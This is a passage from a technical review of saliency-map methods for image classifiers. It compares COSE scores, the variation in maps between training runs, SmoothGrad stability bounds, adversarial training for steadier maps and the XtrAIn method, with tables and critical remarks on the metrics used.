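Daroya, Sun and Maji (*COSE*, 2023) question whether anyone can reliably predict how a map should change when part of a network is randomized, and use checkpoints saved during training instead. Their score combines two quantities based on the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the means, variances and covariance of two maps and equals 1 when they match.

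- **Consistency** $C$ is the average SSIM between the maps of an image and an altered copy, when the alteration leaves the predicted class unchanged. If the alteration moves the image, for example by flipping it, the map is flipped back before the comparison.
- **Sensitivity** $S$ is the average of $1-\mathrm{SSIM}$ when the predicted class differs, either because of an alteration to the image or because one map comes from an earlier checkpoint.

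The final score is their harmonic mean:

$$\mathrm{COSE}=\frac{2SC}{S+C}$$

Taking the harmonic mean of sensitivity and consistency keeps random noise from scoring well. A method with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a consistency of 0.05 scores only 0.095, although the ordinary average of the two is 0.5. A map that never changed would score 0 because its sensitivity would be 0.

Daroya and colleagues evaluated seven methods on two convolutional networks and two transformers, using a supervised and a self-supervised version of each network. They fine-tuned the networks on five datasets, which gives 40 settings.

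| Method | How it works | Average COSE |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | combines late-layer feature maps, weighted by gradients | 64.7% |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | follows a path from a blurred to a sharp image | 63.2% |
| Integrated Gradients | follows a straight line from a black image | 61.3% |
| LIME | fits a simple linear model around the input | 60.1% |
| SmoothGrad | averages gradients over noisy copies | 57.9% |
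| Guided Integrated Gradients | changes the pixels with the smallest gradients first | 54.7% |
| Grad-CAM++ | adds second derivatives to Grad-CAM | 54.6% |

Grad-CAM scored highest in 65% of the settings, but its average score was only slightly higher than the next method's. Its scores varied much more between settings than the average scores did between methods, ranging from 71.5% for a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 to 44.0% for a ResNet on photographs of 200 bird species, where Integrated Gradients scored 60.1%. Every method scored higher on average for transformers than for convolutional networks.

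COSE only partly measures how maps respond to training, because its sensitivity component combines responses to different checkpoints with responses to altered images. Grad-CAM also had the highest average consistency, which raises its score but does not involve training. Daroya and colleagues note that Grad-CAM's broad highlighted areas limit its sensitivity to changes in the model.

A separate comparison measured how similar the map at each training epoch was to the final map, and related that similarity to the network's accuracy. Similarity rose significantly with accuracy for Grad-CAM and LIME, but did not correlate significantly with it for Guided Integrated Gradients. However, any map that gradually approaches its final state would produce a positive correlation if accuracy rose over the same period.

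A new prediction also may not need a new map. With two classes, the gradients of $z_A-z_B$ and $z_B-z_A$ differ only in sign, so their absolute maps are identical. If a checkpoint reverses its prediction using the same pixels, an unchanged map may be correct, but COSE penalizes the method for it.

### Equally accurate networks with different maps

To study variation between training runs, Woerl and colleagues trained 30 ResNet18 networks on 128×128-pixel images from Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. The networks started from different random weights and saw the data in different random batches, but their validation accuracies were all between 87.4% and 89.1%.

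For each image, Woerl and colleagues averaged the 30 logit gradients to get a mean map $\mu$. They also computed the standard deviation $\sigma$ at every pixel. The signal-to-noise ratio is

$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\lVert\sigma\rVert}$$

The ratio of the part the networks shared to the variation between them averaged 0.589, so the variation was about 1.7 times as large as the shared part. The ratio was no higher for images that the networks predicted well. For a picture of a golf ball, the area that one network highlighted hardly overlapped with the average across networks.

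We can convert this ratio into an approximate cosine similarity between two runs. If their maps have similar overall sizes and vary independently around the mean, the expected similarity is about

$$\frac{\mathrm{SNR}^2}{1+\mathrm{SNR}^2}$$

The table applies this to the Imagenette results. SHAP, the only method new to this table, approximates a feature's average effect across many combinations of the other features. In this table, SmoothGrad averages Integrated Gradients maps instead of plain gradients.

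| Method, ResNet18 | SNR, CIFAR-10 | SNR, Imagenette | Approximate similarity between runs, Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.555 | 0.589 | 0.26 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.742 | 0.695 | 0.33 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.789 | 0.681 | 0.32 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.628 | 0.650 | 0.30 |
| SHAP | 0.365 | 0.386 | 0.13 |
| LIME | 0.772 | 0.997 | 0.50 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 1.112 | 1.171 | 0.58 |
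| Grad-CAM, top layer | 1.593 | 2.363 | 0.85 |

These similarities are slightly too high because averaging 30 maps does not remove all the noise. Even 30 unrelated maps would give an SNR of about $1/\sqrt{30}=0.18$. Correcting for this lowers the similarity from 0.26 to 0.24 for the gradient and from 0.13 to 0.10 for SHAP.

Grad-CAM's advantage is harder to interpret. Its standard version discards negative values, and maps without negative values share a positive average even if their patterns are unrelated. For example, if every entry were an independent, uniform random number between 0 and 1, the mean would be 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.289, giving an SNR of 1.73 with no shared pattern. The top-layer heatmap is also coarse, so it has less fine detail to vary. Woerl and colleagues found a similar ranking with structural similarity, but on only four images.

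An attribution method can be correct even if its maps vary widely across training runs. Two equally accurate networks can rely on different features of a dog, and each map can be correct for its own network. Woerl and colleagues point out that a method more specific to the features a network uses may also show more of the differences between networks. The variation becomes a problem when someone uses one network's map as evidence about dogs in general.

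### Where the variation comes from

Woerl and colleagues trained another set of networks from a fixed initialisation to separate the effect of the starting weights from the randomness of training. The average SNR was 0.830, compared with 0.694 when the initialisation varied. (The 0.694 differs from the 0.589 above, although both come from ResNet18 networks.) If the mean map has the same size in both sets, fixing the starting weights removed about 30% of the noise variance, and the rest came from the randomness of training.

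This estimate may be off because a shared initialisation can leave the same pattern of noise in every network, which the SNR formula would count as signal. But the maps still highlighted different places, so different starting weights are not the only cause.

The variation also appeared with a different training method. The main networks used Adam with a schedule designed for fast training. Another 30 networks, trained for 30 epochs with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, were slightly less accurate and had an SNR of 0.79. Replacing batch normalisation with instance normalisation raised the SNR only from 0.694 to 0.702.

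Woerl and colleagues then trained 20 networks on FashionMNIST for each combination of depth (one to four convolutional layers) and width (4 to 128 filters). The SNR increased roughly in proportion to the square root of the width, which is consistent with averaging over more independent paths. Deeper networks had a lower SNR.

Adding ReLUs or max pooling caused the clearest drop in consistency between runs. The most consistent maps came from simple linear networks, whose training problem is convex, so different runs can't end up in separate local minima. Even these maps varied somewhat, which Woerl and colleagues suggest was due to imperfect optimisation. Weights that training never changes could also explain the variation. In the four-pixel example, the always-black pixel kept its random starting weight however long training continued.

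### Averaging the maps of many networks

Woerl and colleagues propose reducing the noise by averaging the maps of independently trained networks. The noise falls with the square root of the number of networks, so averaging raises the SNR about 5.5-fold with 30 networks and 7-fold with 50. For the Imagenette gradients, averaging 30 networks would raise the SNR from 0.589 to about 3.2, but would require 30 training runs.

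Averaging attribution maps across repeated training runs shows which features networks of this kind tend to use. The average is useful for studying the data, but less useful for finding out why one network made a mistake. If half the networks respond to a dog's ears and half to its nose, the average highlights both, even though no single network uses both.

Averaging also leaves every error that the maps share. If a feature is saturated in all 30 networks, its average gradient is still 0.

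### Smoothing the map

SmoothGrad needs only one network, so it would be a much cheaper remedy if it worked as well. Ye and Farnia analysed it by asking how far a map can move when one training example changes. They bound the largest expected change, which they call the stability error. For the plain gradient, after $T$ steps of stochastic gradient descent on $n$ examples, the bound is

$$\frac{\Gamma}{q\,(n-1)}\,(2cL)^{q}\,T^{1-q},\qquad q=\frac{1}{1+\beta c}$$

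The learning rate at step $t$ is at most $c/t$. $L$ limits how fast the loss changes with the weights, $\beta$ limits how fast that rate changes, and $\Gamma$ depends on the sizes of the weight matrices. The bound falls with more training data and rises with longer training. If $\beta c=1$, quadrupling the number of steps doubles the bound.

Adding SmoothGrad noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ multiplies the bound by $(K/\sigma)^{q}$, where $K$ depends on the weights, so the bound improves only when $\sigma$ is larger than $K$. Ye and Farnia summarise the improvement as a factor of $1/\sigma$, but their theorem gives that rate only when $\beta c$ is close to 0. At $\beta c=1$, doubling $\sigma$ lowers the bound by 29%.

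Smoothing also moves the map away from the original gradient. This distance is called the fidelity error, and its bound is proportional to $\sigma\sqrt m$, where $\sigma$ is the noise level and $m$ is the number of input features.

Both quantities measure the absolute distance between maps. Multiplying every map by 0.1 would reduce the stability error tenfold without making the patterns any more alike. Wide noise can have a similar effect because gradients with opposite signs cancel in the average. The paper's tests with normalised comparisons are more useful for judging whether two networks highlight the same pixels.

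In those tests, Ye and Farnia compared pairs of networks on ImageNet images. One pair of ResNet50 networks was trained on separate sets of 500,000 images, another pair was trained with different procedures, and further pairs had different architectures. The noise was 15% of the pixel range, with 100 samples. Besides SSIM, they measured the overlap between the two sets of 500 highest-scoring pixels, dividing the number of pixels in both sets by the number in at least one.

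| What differs between the networks | Method | SSIM, before → after smoothing | Overlap, before → after smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | Gradient | 0.163 → 0.227 | 0.061 → 0.122 |
| Training images | Integrated Gradients | 0.270 → 0.326 | 0.085 → 0.163 |
| Training images | Grad-CAM | 0.872 → 0.846 | 0.110 → 0.158 |
| Training procedure | Gradient | 0.150 → 0.179 | 0.050 → 0.092 |
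| Training procedure | Integrated Gradients | 0.259 → 0.294 | 0.072 → 0.141 |
| Training procedure | Grad-CAM | 0.729 → 0.754 | 0.070 → 0.165 |
| ResNet50 and a Swin transformer | Gradient | 0.095 → 0.140 | 0.025 → 0.068 |

Smoothing roughly doubled the overlap for the gradient, from 0.061 to 0.122. This is an increase from about 57 shared pixels out of 500 to about 109, so most of the highest-scoring pixels still differed.

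Grad-CAM also looks less stable when measured by overlap than by SSIM. With different training procedures, its unsmoothed maps had an SSIM of 0.729 but slightly less overlap than those of Integrated Gradients. Two broad heatmaps can cover the same region and still peak in different places.

Woerl and colleagues found less benefit from smoothing. Adding SmoothGrad to Integrated Gradients raised the SNR for all three architectures on CIFAR-10 but for none on Imagenette. They tested SmoothGrad on only 50 images per dataset and Integrated Gradients on a different subset, so the comparison is imprecise.

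Some of the agreement between smoothed maps may also come from the image. SmoothGrad maps still show the image's edges when the network has random weights, so two networks given the same image produce maps that share those edges. Comparing a trained network's smoothed map with a random network's would show how much agreement arises without learning.

### Changing how the network trains

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, try to make saliency maps more stable by changing the network. They study stability when the input changes slightly, so their results do not show whether repeated training runs would produce similar maps.

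Their analysis starts with a single unit $f(x)=H(w\cdot x)$, whose gradient is $H'(w\cdot x)\,w$. If the input moves from $x$ to $x'$, the map changes by at most

$$\max|H''|\;\lVert w\rVert^2\,\lVert x'-x\rVert$$

The map is therefore steadier when the activation bends less and the weights are smaller. As weights grow during training, this guarantee becomes weaker.

The experiments compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which alters each training image slightly to raise its loss and then trains the network on the altered image. A third setup used adversarial training on a network with an added smoothing block. The block blurs the feature maps after an early layer, recombines them with learned weights and adds the result to the originals.

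Adversarial training concentrated the gradient maps on fewer pixels. Their concentration score rose from 0.49 to 0.68 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.54 to 0.74 on FashionMNIST, but only from 0.51 to 0.53 on Imagenette. The maps also changed less when the researchers added noise to the image.

However, adversarial training worsened relative output stability, which compares the change in the map with the change in the logits (lower is better). On FashionMNIST, the score rose from 11.03 to 13.12, and adding the smoothing block reduced it to 11.77. Across three datasets and two attribution methods, smoothing improved on plain adversarial training each time in the main results but never matched ordinary training.

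A ratio can get worse even when maps become steadier, so this may not be the trade-off that Bhusal and colleagues take it to be. Suppose the change in a map falls from 10% to 5% while the change in the logits falls from 1 to 0.25. The ratio doubles from 0.10 to 0.20, even though the map changes half as much. Adversarial training is meant to make predictions less sensitive to small changes, so it can easily shrink the change in the logits, which is the denominator. Reporting the numerator and denominator separately would show whether this happened.

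The researchers also showed gradient maps from FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 to 65 graduate students. On a scale of 1 to 5, the students' trust in the classification averaged 2.02 for ordinary networks, 3.08 for adversarially trained ones and 3.14 with smoothing. Yet the ordinary networks were about ten percentage points more accurate on unaltered images from both datasets, so a clean map can raise trust in a less accurate network.

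### Following each feature's weights through training

All these methods except averaging explain one finished network. In June 2026, Lymperopoulos and colleagues proposed XtrAIn, which instead follows the weight updates associated with each input feature during training and measures how those updates influence the output. They present it as a more stable way to measure a feature's importance, and offer variants that reduce the computation or focus on a particular target.

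The four-pixel example shows why using the training path could help. The network is linear, with one weight per pixel. For the class A image, $(1,1,0,0)$, we can multiply each pixel by the change in its weight since the start of training. At $c=5$, this gives $(5,0,0,0)$, whose entries sum to 5, the change in the output from 0.1 to 5.1. Gradient times input gives $(5.3,-0.2,0,0)$, which still includes the random starting weights.

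This calculation removes the starting weights but gives the third pixel a score of 0 because it is black in this image, even though the gradient there is $-4.9$ and brightening the pixel would lower the output considerably. Like gradient times input, the score measures contribution instead of sensitivity.

In deeper networks, each update's effect depends on weights in other layers, which also started at random, so removing the first layer's starting values would not make two runs agree. Like the decomposition by Eichin and colleagues, XtrAIn needs a record of training, so it cannot explain a network when only the final weights are available.

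### The methods side by side

The table combines these results with those on saturation. A dash marks combinations with no direct result in these studies. The LRP entry on training comes from Terzieva and colleagues. The Grad-CAM entry on saturation is a suggestion by Woerl and colleagues that they did not test.

| Method | Response to saturation | Response to training or random weights | Variation between runs | Cost |
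|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 in a flat region | changes clearly | large | one backward pass |
| Gradient times input | 0 in a flat region | signs change, outline remains | — | one backward pass |
| Integrated Gradients | recovers the effect with a suitable baseline | signs change, outline remains | large | usually 20 to 300 gradients |
| DeepLIFT | recovers the effect with a suitable baseline | — | large | one backward pass, plus a forward pass for the baseline |
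| SmoothGrad | nonzero if the noise reaches a slope | changes, but edges can remain | mixed results, sometimes smaller than without smoothing | about 50 gradients |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0 in a flat region | barely changes | — | one backward pass |
| Grad-CAM, top layer | may be less affected | changes clearly | smaller overall, but the peaks move | one partial backward pass |
| LRP | — | grows and becomes more concentrated | — | one backward pass |
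| LIME | — | approaches the final map as accuracy rises | moderate | many forward passes |
| SHAP | — | — | largest of those tested | depends on the version |
| Gradient averaged over $n$ networks | 0 if the region is flat in every network | — | falls like $1/\sqrt n$ | $n$ training runs |
| XtrAIn | — | uses the weight updates directly | — | a record of training |
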